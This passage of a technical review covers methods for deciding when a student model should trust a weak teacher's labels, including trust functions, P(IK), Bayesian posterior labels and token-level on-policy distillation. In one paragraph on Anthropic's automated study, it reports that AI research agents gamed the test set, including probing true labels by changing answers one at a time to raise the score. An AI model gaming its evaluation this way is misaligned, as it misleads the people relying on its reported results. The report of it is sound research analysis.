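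The researchers also used each student as the teacher of the next, from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B, with filtering at every step. The final student reached 48.2%, compared with 40.0% with true labels. The same model reached 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher, and 39.1% at the end of a chain without filtering. These results don't show that fewer true labels are needed, because training the trust functions also requires labelled puzzles.

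### Choosing a threshold

In these experiments, the researchers had every filter keep the same number of labels, fixed in advance, which makes the comparison between filters fair. For general knowledge and mathematics, they based that number on how many of the teacher's labels were correct. This requires true labels for the target data, which aren't available in the situation the method is for.

*Trust Functions* therefore proposes a rule that needs true labels for only a small sample of the target data. For each possible threshold θ, the developer counts the sampled labels that score at least θ, n(θ), and the fraction of them that are wrong, r̂(θ). Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average in a sample can be from the true average, then gives an upper limit on the error rate:

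U(θ) = r̂(θ) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n(θ)))

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most U(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which U(θ) is at most α, the acceptable error rate.

Suppose 500 sampled labels pass a threshold and 15 of them, or 3%, are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20 / 1000) = 0.055, so the upper limit is about 8.5%. The threshold is acceptable if α is 10% but not if it is 5%. Hoeffding's bound is conservative here because it does not account for low error rates varying less from sample to sample. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.6%.

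The guarantee weakens when the developer tries many thresholds, because one of them may pass by luck. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 3,000 thresholds, the limit in the example rises from 8.5% to 13.5%. In the chess test, which had 3,000 labelled puzzles and α = δ = 0.1, no threshold passed after this correction.

Without it, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles. The error rate among those kept was below 10%, but the rule no longer guaranteed this. To restore the guarantee, a developer can choose the threshold using one part of the sample and compute the limit using the other, or try fewer thresholds.

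### Predicting whether the student knows the answer

Replacing a label with the student's own answer depends on knowing which questions the student can answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict this about themselves, calling the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They had a 52-billion-parameter model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained an extra output of the model to predict the fraction of its answers that were correct.

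On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864. On other tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.928 for arithmetic to 0.606 for story completion, and the probabilities were often badly calibrated, mostly too low. Training on four tasks instead of one raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither version had trained on.

P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The score therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much. This limits its use for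 correcting a teacher, since the teacher's label is probably already right on questions that are easy for every model.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses P(IK) to decide where the student's own label should replace the teacher's. The student first answers questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and an extra output learns to predict whether each answer is right. During training on the target task, the label for each question is

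- the student's own answer, if P(IK) is above 0.8;
- 0.9 × the teacher's label + 0.1 × an average of the labels in the same batch, if it is not.

The average gives more weight to questions that the student represents similarly. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the average is 0.8, the new label is 0.44. The adjustment is at most 0.1, so it changes the favoured answer only when the teacher is nearly undecided.

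The student in these experiments was Qwen-14B, and the questions came from three sets of yes-or-no questions. The table shows percentage accuracy. "Best other loss" is the highest accuracy achieved with any of four alternatives, which were the product of the two models' predictions, AdaptConf, reverse KL and another divergence.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Plain training | OpenAI's confidence loss | Best other loss | Selective method | True labels |
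|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

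The selective method was best in all six cases, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, but it also had the true labels from ARC, which the other methods did not. The researchers tested the effect of this extra data by training the student on it without replacing any of the teacher's labels. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, the full method gained about 2.5 points over plain training on each task. The extra data alone gained 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. So between a third and three quarters of the improvement came from the extra true labels. Choosing between the two models' labels, together with the batch averaging, added 0.6 to 1.6 points.

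P(IK) transferred well from ARC to SciQ, which also contains science questions, with an AUC of 0.89. The AUC was 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA, which test reading comprehension, and 0.64 on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense. It was 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. The GSM8K result contradicts the researchers' conclusion that P(IK) generalizes across tasks and difficulties, including to mathematics.

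The published examples raise another doubt. In each, the student has to decide whether a proposed answer is correct. The three examples with a P(IK) of 99.6% all propose a correct answer, such as "cancer" for the disease caused by an unregulated cell cycle. The three with a P(IK) of about 13% all propose a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for what forms when certain pollutants dissolve in rain. A student that recognised "acid snow" as wrong would know the answer to the question, so its P(IK) should be high. Six examples prove little, but they suggest that P(IK) partly reflects whether the proposed answer is correct.

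### Dropping a label or replacing it

If both predictors were perfect, the two methods would differ as follows.

| Who is right | Trust function | Selective method |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | Keeps the correct label | Uses the student's correct answer |
| Teacher only | Keeps the correct label | Keeps the teacher's correct label |
| Student only | Drops the wrong label | Uses the student's correct answer |
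| Neither | Drops the wrong label | Keeps the teacher's wrong label |

When the student is right and the teacher is wrong, replacing the teacher's label with the student's own answer often gives the student only a little to learn from. Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the teacher's hard label is wrong. Training on the teacher's label gives a gradient of 0.9 on the correct answer's logit, which lowers that answer's probability. The gradient is 0 if the developer drops the label and −0.1 if the student's own answer replaces it. Dropping the label therefore provides nearly all of the benefit of replacing it.

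The student's own answer has a stronger effect when the student is less certain (at a probability of 0.55 the gradient is −0.45), but such an answer is also more likely to be wrong. P(IK) is meant to screen out these errors, but it does so only if it is well calibrated on the new task. If its scores are too high, the student's errors replace correct labels. If they are too low, few questions pass the 0.8 cut-off and the method becomes almost the same as plain training.

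Dropping labels avoids this risk but needs more data. If the Qwen3 chess teacher is right on 6.9% of the available puzzles, collecting 50,000 labels of which 95% are correct requires nearly 700,000 puzzles. Dropping labels also removes the questions that are hard for the teacher. Neither paper compares dropping with replacing on the same examples. A third option is to calculate a compromise label from both models using Bayes' rule.

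### The need for some true labels

With several teachers, their disagreements can help indicate how reliable their labels are, without any true labels. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, treat the teachers' labels as samples from a wider range of opinion. The student learns to predict a distribution over possible soft labels, which reflects both the average opinion and how much opinions vary. With five teachers on SciQ and OpenAI's confidence term, this method achieved a PGR of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for a weighted sum of the five teachers' losses. Without the confidence term, the Bayesian method had no advantage (0.63 against 0.64).

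Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the teachers share. Li and Cai (2026) prove more generally, in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, that without true labels it can be impossible to know whether a student will improve on its teacher. In their example, u, z and v are independent and equal to 1 or −1 at random, and the student can use u and z but not v. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v, and data without true labels look the same in both cases. The student's mean squared error is higher than the teacher's in the first case (4.25 versus 3.25) but lower in the second (8.25 versus 11.25).

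The example also shows that two equally accurate teachers can produce students of different quality. A student can ignore errors that depend on v, because it can't represent them, but it copies errors that depend on u. Trust functions select labels for accuracy alone, so they can't account for this difference.

A few true labels may be enough to choose between teachers. Li and Cai show that finding the best weights for m teachers requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. The extra error from estimating them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of true labels. These results apply to linear students with squared loss, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. In the chess tests, a trust function, which judges each label separately, needed at least a thousand labelled examples to work reasonably well.

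In Li and Cai's analysis, the true labels come from the target data, but weak-to-strong training is meant for questions that people can't reliably answer, so a developer would have to train the predictor on easier questions and hope that it transfers. The mathematics experiment in *Trust Functions* is the closest test of this, and its result is discouraging for the hardest problems. With the Qwen3-1.7B teacher, the filter kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems in OMNI-MATH but only 51 of the 1,847 in the two hardest groups, and about 10 of those 51 labels were correct.

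## Combining teacher and student by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the two models' predictions according to how often the teacher is wrong. The student's own prediction is the starting estimate, or prior, and the teacher's answer is the evidence. The more reliable the teacher, the further its answer moves the estimate. The student then trains on the result, called the posterior. In 2026 Anthropic published a method of this type, which AI agents had developed while looking for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels.

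### Posterior labels and linear mixtures

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The student gives A a probability of 0.8, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right with probability r whichever answer is true. If A is true, the teacher has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − r. If B is true, it has answered correctly, which happens with probability r. Bayes' rule weights these two cases by the student's prior:

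P(A | teacher picks B) = 0.8(1 − r) / [0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r]

For a teacher that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31, so the label now favours B. At 60% accuracy it is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73. At 50% it stays at 0.8, because answers that are no better than chance provide no evidence.

The table also shows the trust weight w that would give the same target in a linear mixture that uses the teacher's answer as a hard label.

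| How often the teacher is right | Posterior for A if the teacher picks B | Equivalent w | Posterior for A if the teacher picks A | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

A fixed weight of 0.5 would set the target for A at 0.4 whenever the teacher picks B, however reliable the teacher is. Even for a single teacher, the weight that would match Bayes' rule depends on whether the student and teacher agree. If the teacher's soft label gives A 0.9, Bayes' rule gives A 0.97, because two independent sources that agree should give more confidence than either does alone. No weighted average of the student's 0.8 and the teacher's 0.9 can exceed 0.9.

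Bayes' rule is addition when written in log-odds. The student's log-odds for A are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A teacher that is right 90% of the time adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 if it picks A and subtracts 2.20 if it picks B. If it picks B, the combined log-odds for A are −0.81, which is a probability of 0.31. OpenAI's product-of-predictions loss computes the same sum but uses the teacher's stated probability instead of its actual accuracy.

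The student's probabilities need to be accurate too. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) recalibrates the model's output before combining it with a person's answer. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.8, but the teacher, who is right 70% of the time, picks B. If the student's 0.8 is accurate, the posterior for A is 0.63. If the student is right only 65% of the time when it gives 0.8, the correct posterior is 0.44, and the label should favour B.

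### Estimating error rates without true labels

The calculation needs the teacher's error rate, which a developer cannot count directly without true labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) estimated it from disagreements between the student and its teachers, who were crowd workers labelling images. Older methods compare the workers with one another, so they need several labels per image. With only one, they estimate that every worker is perfect.

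Khetan and colleagues first train a model on the raw labels. They then treat its predictions as the truth, count how often each worker's labels differ from them, compute posterior labels and train the model again. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. The method depends on the model not memorizing the errors in its training labels, because if it did, its predictions would match every worker's labels.

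Their prior is the overall frequency of each class, not the student's prediction for the image. With two equally common classes, an answer from a worker who is right 90% of the time always becomes a label of 0.9. The student's predictions affect the labels only through the estimated error rates.

On CIFAR-10 images with one label each from simulated workers, the method did nearly as well as a version that knew the workers' true error rates. The gain was small on MS-COCO, a set of photographs each labeled by about nine real workers. The F1 score was 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with the older method, 0.451 with the new one and 0.512 with true labels.

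Estimating one error rate per worker is useful when a pool contains both good and bad workers. With a single teacher, one error rate would apply equally to all its labels, so the estimate has to vary by example.

### Anthropic's automated study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel as research agents. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, loosely worded direction to explore. The agents proposed methods, ran the training themselves and shared their findings.

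The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Before the agents started, two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93.

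### The EM posterior method

One of the five, the EM posterior method, reached a PGR of 0.78. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here the true labels) and refitting a model to those estimates. The method works as follows:

1. **Prior.** Before any fine-tuning, the student compares each pair of replies under several prompt wordings and in both orders. Each comparison gives a margin, log P(A) − log P(B).
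2. **Error rates.** A small model estimates how likely the teacher is to pick A when A is better, and when B is better.
3. **Posterior.** Bayes' rule combines the prior, the error rates and the teacher's label. The method then softens the uncertain posteriors further and keeps the confident ones sharp.
4. **Training.** The student trains on the posteriors. Its new predictions serve to re-estimate the error rates and recompute the posteriors, and the cycle runs twice.

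Suppose three wordings of the question, each asked with the two replies in both orders, give margins of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1. The average is 1.38, which gives a prior of 0.8 for A if it is treated as log-odds. Asking in both orders helps cancel any preference for the reply that comes first.

The two rates in the second step are

T(x) = P(teacher picks A | A is better) = σ(a·f(x) + a₀)

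F(x) = P(teacher picks A | B is better) = σ(b·f(x) + b₀)

where σ is the logistic function and f(x) is a list of four features: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the student's preference matches the teacher's label. If the teacher picks A, the prior odds of A are multiplied by T/F. If it picks B, the factor is (1 − T)/(1 − F).

Separate rates matter when a teacher favours one answer, because its choice of the other answer is then stronger evidence. For example, a teacher with T = 0.9 and F = 0.4 picks A too often. When it picks B, its answer multiplies the odds of A by 0.1/0.6, and a prior of 0.8 for A drops to 0.40. An unbiased teacher with the same average accuracy of 75% would lower it only to 0.57.

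The method chooses a, a₀, b and b₀ to make the teacher's actual labels as probable as possible. This is where the lack of true labels causes trouble. If P(A) is the student's prior, the teacher picks A with probability

P(A)·T(x) + (1 − P(A))·F(x)

When T and F are equal, the truth has no effect on this probability, and the posterior is the prior. Such a solution can still fit the labels well if the four features predict them. A good fit therefore shows that the method can predict the teacher's answers, but not how often those answers are right. Another problem is that the fourth feature already depends on the teacher's label, so the result is not a true likelihood and the posteriors may be poorly calibrated.

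Repeating the cycle can also count the same evidence twice. In the example with a 90% accurate teacher, the first posterior for A is 0.31. If the student learned to predict exactly 0.31 and that became the next prior, the same teacher label would lower the posterior to 0.05. After enough rounds, the student would copy the teacher. Khetan and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical analysis by assuming fresh examples in every round. Anthropic's agents stopped after two rounds and, going by the pseudocode, fine-tuned the original model afresh each time, which limits the double counting but does not remove it.

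Wen and colleagues report no results for the method with parts removed, so we don't know how much Bayes' rule contributed to its PGR of 0.78. One of the agents' simpler methods reached 0.68. It trained the student for two epochs on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. When the researchers tuned training on confident labels by hand, its PGR was no more than 0.23. The gap between these two related methods is far larger than the 0.10 between the simpler method and EM posterior, so tuning may matter as much as the formula. Wen and colleagues remark that modelling the probability that a label is correct sounds elegant but may do worse than simple self-distillation.

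Image classification provides better evidence for the general recipe. In *Model the Annotation, Not the Noise*, Geng, Bao and colleagues (2026) adapted a model pretrained on images and text, using 16 noisily labelled images per class. Their method also multiplies the model's prediction by an estimated error rate for each image. This rate depends on how poorly the image matches the name of a class, and the likely wrong labels are classes with similar names. Early in training, a penalty keeps the method from treating too many labels as errors.

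With half the labels wrong in DTD, a set of texture photographs, the full method averaged 57.7% accuracy over two kinds of noise. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when Geng and colleagues fitted the noisy labels directly instead of training on posteriors, and to 55.9% when they removed the information about similar classes. On pet photographs with half the labels changed to similar classes, the method scored 89.5%, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier method. On Food101N, a set of food photographs with real labelling errors, the gain was only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Artificial noise probably suits the method better because the researchers generated it from similarities between classes, much as the method assumes.

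### When teacher and student share errors

Multiplying the two models' evidence assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer is known. If both models make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The table uses a student that is right on 80% of questions, always with a confidence of 0.8, and a teacher that is right on 90%. It compares independent errors with a case in which the teacher is wrong on 40% of the questions the student gets wrong.

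| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the student right | 8% | 2% |
| Only the teacher right | 18% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Probability that an agreed answer is right | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Probability that the student is right when they disagree | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Each model has the same accuracy in both columns, so Bayes' rule, assuming independent errors, would still give 0.97 and 0.31. It would be overconfident when the models agree and give the student too much weight when they disagree.

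Shared errors also distort the estimate of the teacher's reliability, r. They raise the rate of agreement between teacher and student from 74% to 86%. A developer who knew that the student was right 80% of the time and assumed independence would expect an agreement rate of 0.2 + 0.6r. This is only 80% even for a perfect teacher, so the best fit to 86% is r = 1. The method would then accept every teacher label as correct, including the 10% that are wrong.

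The EM posterior method can partly represent shared errors, because its estimated rates depend on the student's margins. But it cannot detect them from the teacher's labels alone, for the same reason that Li and Cai give for several teachers with a common error. Adding the student's prediction does not help if the student has the same error.

Such errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. The two Qwen models also come from the same company.

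When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the similarity of their mistakes depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much this overlap exceeds what the models' accuracy would predict. They trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 tasks with OpenAI's confidence loss. Students gained less from teachers whose mistakes resembled their own (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student. After controlling for those differences, it shrinks to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but doesn't prove that the overlap causes the smaller gains.

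Goel and colleagues' results also show why a weak teacher's evidence can be worth keeping. The student trained on the teacher's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on true labels got wrong. A method that relied only on the student's own predictions would discard this information.

Even if the errors were independent, the posterior labels could be imperfect because the prior can be wrong. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models label correction as the student inferring which concept underlies the weak labels. The corrected labels are better than the originals, but they remain biased as long as the student gives some probability to the wrong concepts.

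### Weighting by agreement

The agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 doesn't compute a compromise label. It changes how often the student sees each example. First it trains a probe, a simple classifier on the student's hidden states, to give consistent answers when the two replies swap places. This needs no labels, but it leaves open which of the probe's two outputs means "better". The method picks the one that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. Each example then gets a weight:

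- max(c_p, c_t), if the probe and the teacher agree;
- ε·min(c_p, c_t), if they disagree.

Here c_p and c_t are the confidences of the probe and the teacher, and ε is a small number. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if the two agree and 0.07 if they disagree, so the student trains on an agreed example about 13 times as often as a disputed one. For disputed examples, this has the same effect on average as giving the student's own prediction a high trust weight while holding that prediction fixed.

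Under Bayes' rule, a reliable teacher would correct the student on those examples, whereas this method mostly skips them. It therefore loses some of the teacher's information but avoids estimating the teacher's error rate. Shared errors affect both approaches, since a wrong answer gets full weight when the probe and the teacher agree on it.

The agreement weights may not account for most of the 0.93. After one pass through the weighted data, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves it in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places. This stage uses no labels, and it rewards consistent wrong answers as much as consistent right ones. The method then averages 16 students, which often improves accuracy by itself.

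### Smoothing by learnability

Another method, with a PGR of 0.62, judges labels by how much the student learns from them. It splits the data in half, trains a model on the teacher's labels for each half, and uses each model to relabel the half it has not seen. A new copy of the student then trains on these labels, and the method records how far the loss on each example falls between its first and last appearance:

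learnability(x) = first loss − last loss

The agents called this quantity "epiplexity", a term from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). The paper uses the term for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data, and defines it through the shortest description of the data together with a model of it. The drop in loss on one example only roughly approximates this.

The 60% of examples with the largest drops keep their labels. The other labels move towards 0.5, and they move further when the drop is smaller. If u is an example's rank as a fraction, with the smallest drop at 0, a label with u below 0.4 moves (1 − u/0.4)² of the way to 0.5. At u = 0.3, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.875, and at u = 0.1 it becomes 0.675. Unlike the posterior labels, these labels move towards 0.5 regardless of which answer the student rates as more likely.

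The loss may drop only slightly because the label is noise that the student cannot learn, or because the student knew the answer from the start. If the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the drop is only 0.03, and the method may soften a correct label. If the student memorizes a wrong label and the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.2, the label stays sharp because the drop is large. Relabelling removes some random errors beforehand, but systematic errors would pass this test.

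### Results beyond the original test

The study's PGRs are probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The test set therefore acted as a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also discovered true labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

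They then applied two of the agents' ideas to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the predictions the student made before fine-tuning, which were much poorer on code.

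A posterior label has the same weakness. Suppose the student always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 but is right only half the time, while the teacher is right 60% of the time. When the two disagree, Bayes' rule gives the student's answer a probability of 0.73, so the posterior always favours the student's answer. The labels would then be right 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the teacher's labels alone.

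Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM posterior, which was not the agents' highest-scoring method, although the summary calls it their most effective. The best configuration improved results on a chat preference dataset by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the method's first step, where the model's margins between the two replies were too small to correct many labels. With a prior of 0.52 for A and a 70% accurate teacher that picks B, for example, the posterior for A is 0.32, so the label still favours the teacher's answer. They asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and suggest that letting it reason first might produce a more useful prior.

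## Trusting the teacher token by token in language models

A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, and a teacher may be right about some of them and wrong about others. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives the student a separate signal for every token, so the trust weight can vary within an answer.

### How on-policy distillation works

Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a question, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities p.
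2. The teacher reads this answer without writing anything itself. At each position it computes its own probabilities q for the next token, given the student's text so far.
3. Each token that the student chose gets a score, its advantage: A = log q(token) − log p(token).
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

If the student samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.2, the advantage is −1.39 when the teacher's probability for that token is 0.05 and 1.10 when it is 0.6. Averaged over the student's samples, these updates lower the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖q). Some versions compare the two models' full distributions at each position, which takes more memory but gives a less noisy signal.

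In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text, including its mistakes, and gets thousands of signals per answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it one. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which the method matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with a tenth of the compute.

A developer can trust the teacher less at one token by multiplying that token's loss by 1 − w. This leaves the student closer to its own prediction, as in version (a) of the mixed target.

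### Why a strong teacher can be unreliable

The teacher has to predict how text it did not write should continue, often after a mistake. If the student has written "3 × 4 = 14", the teacher may split its probability between continuing with 14 and correcting the error.

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou, et al., 2026) adds further evidence that text length is not the only cause of the teacher's decline. A 1.5-billion-parameter student began answers to AIME competition problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher continued them. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher reached the right result and the less probability it gave to its top token. The teacher's confidence stayed significantly higher on its own text.

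In *SCOPE*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off a student's wrong answers to mathematics problems at various points and had a 7B teacher finish them. They grouped the answers by the teacher's perplexity, which is high when the teacher gives the student's tokens low probabilities. The teacher recovered from low-perplexity answers up to 19.4 percentage points more often than from high-perplexity ones. When it took over after 80% of a wrong answer, however, it recovered only about 35% of the time, even in the best group.

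A teacher can also mislead a student without making a mistake. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, write u for the ideal probabilities of the next token, and show that the teacher's pull helps at that token only if

(q − p)·(u − p) > 0

Suppose the student has begun to solve two equations by substitution. The three possible next tokens would switch to another valid method, continue with substitution or introduce an error. The student gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, while the ideal probabilities u, which are unknown in practice, are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. A teacher that usually uses the other method gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The product is −0.1, so moving the student toward the teacher is harmful here even though both methods are correct.

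### Four reliability signals

EOPD, from Jin and colleagues, uses the teacher's entropy as its signal. PW-OPSD, from *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the token's position in the answer. RG-OPD, from *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), uses the result of a program's check on the whole answer. VCRD, from *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (Saadi and Wang, 2026), uses a separate model to score the teacher's and the student's next steps against each other.

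| Scheme | Signal | Effect on the teacher's influence | Average gain over the same training without the signal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOPD | Teacher's entropy | Adds a second teacher loss where entropy is high | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| PW-OPSD | Position in the answer | Reduces it early in the answer | 0.35 to 0.50 |
| RG-OPD | Verdict on the answer, and which model gives it more probability | Removes it for some whole answers | 2.8 to 2.9 |
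| VCRD | Scores for the two next steps | Raises it where the student's step scores higher | 2.1 in mathematics, 3.1 in code |

The gains were measured on different models and benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the signals. Only PW-OPSD and RG-OPD reduce the teacher's influence where the signal suggests the teacher is unreliable. The other two schemes vary the strength of the teaching for other reasons.

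### Teacher entropy

The EOPD loss at each token is

- reverse KL, if the teacher's entropy H(q) is at most 0.8;
- reverse KL + KL(q‖p), if it is higher.

A teacher that splits its probability equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which is too low to trigger the extra term, while three equally likely tokens give 1.10 nats, which is enough. The extra term is a divergence, computed over the teacher's top 16 tokens, that trains the student to cover all the tokens the teacher rates as likely.

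Jin and colleagues added it to preserve variety. After ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, the student Qwen3-1.7B-Base had an entropy of at least 1.0 at 6.8% of the tokens in its answers, compared with 18.5% for the teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) attributes the loss of entropy mainly to reverse KL, which lowered the student's entropy with every teacher tested, while KL(q‖p) raised it.

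Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain. In a simulation with 80 possible tokens, the student's top choice changed 84 times on average when the teacher's distribution was spread out and 7 times when it was concentrated. This is weaker evidence than these counts suggest, because the researchers gave the spread-out distribution neighbouring peaks that differed in probability by a factor of only 1.2, so the student lost little by switching between them.

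They trained students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per problem. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, average accuracy rose by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 points, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 points. The larger gain on the second measure is consistent with more varied answers.

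*I-SDPO* uses the same signal in the opposite direction. It multiplies the teacher's loss at each token by exp(−β·H(q)), divided by the average of this quantity over all tokens the teacher scores. With β = 1, a token with an entropy of 0.1 gets about four times the weight of one with an entropy of 1.5. Zhang, Ma and colleagues warn that the weight can't correct a teacher that is confidently wrong. Their full method averaged 70.31% accuracy on science questions, compared with 56.67% for reinforcement learning alone. However, it also uses the teacher only for questions on which all the student's attempts fail, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

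The two schemes are based on different interpretations of high entropy. The teacher's entropy may be high because there are several good ways to continue, in which case the student should learn them all, or because the teacher has no good way to continue.

### Position in the answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested directly whether entropy can tell these cases apart. In their form of self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with the correct answer in its prompt. The test used Qwen3-4B and had four steps:

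1. The model solved a problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept its solution if the result was right.
2. The copy with the answer read this solution, and the researchers picked out positions where its entropy was high.
3. At each of these positions, they inserted a next token that the copy favoured and had the model continue without the answer.
4. If the continuations usually failed to reach the right result, they counted the teacher as unreliable at that position.

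The teacher was unreliable at 8 positions and reliable at 271, across 61 problems. Early position separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.95). Four measures of the teacher's uncertainty, including entropy, had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57.

Eight cases is a very small sample, so the interval is wide. The test also puts entropy at a disadvantage because every candidate position already had high entropy. It therefore shows only that entropy can't sort uncertain positions into good and bad ones, not whether teachers are less reliable at uncertain positions than at confident ones.

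PW-OPSD turns the finding into a fixed schedule. For token t in an answer of L tokens, the relative position is r = (t − 0.5)/L, and the teacher's share is

1 − w = 0.25 + 0.75·σ((r − 0.30)/0.10)

where σ is the logistic function. The trust weight w on the student's own prediction is therefore about 0.71 at the start of the answer, 0.38 at 30% of its length, 0.09 halfway through and close to 0 at the end. The schedule needs no extra computation by the teacher.

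The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks, averaged over 12 attempts per problem and three evaluation runs.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 95.33 | 75.19 | 66.67 | 43.89 | 70.27 |
| EOPD | 95.33 | 73.61 | 65.65 | 41.94 | 69.13 |
| PW-OPSD | 95.34 | 76.20 | 67.78 | 43.33 | 70.66 |
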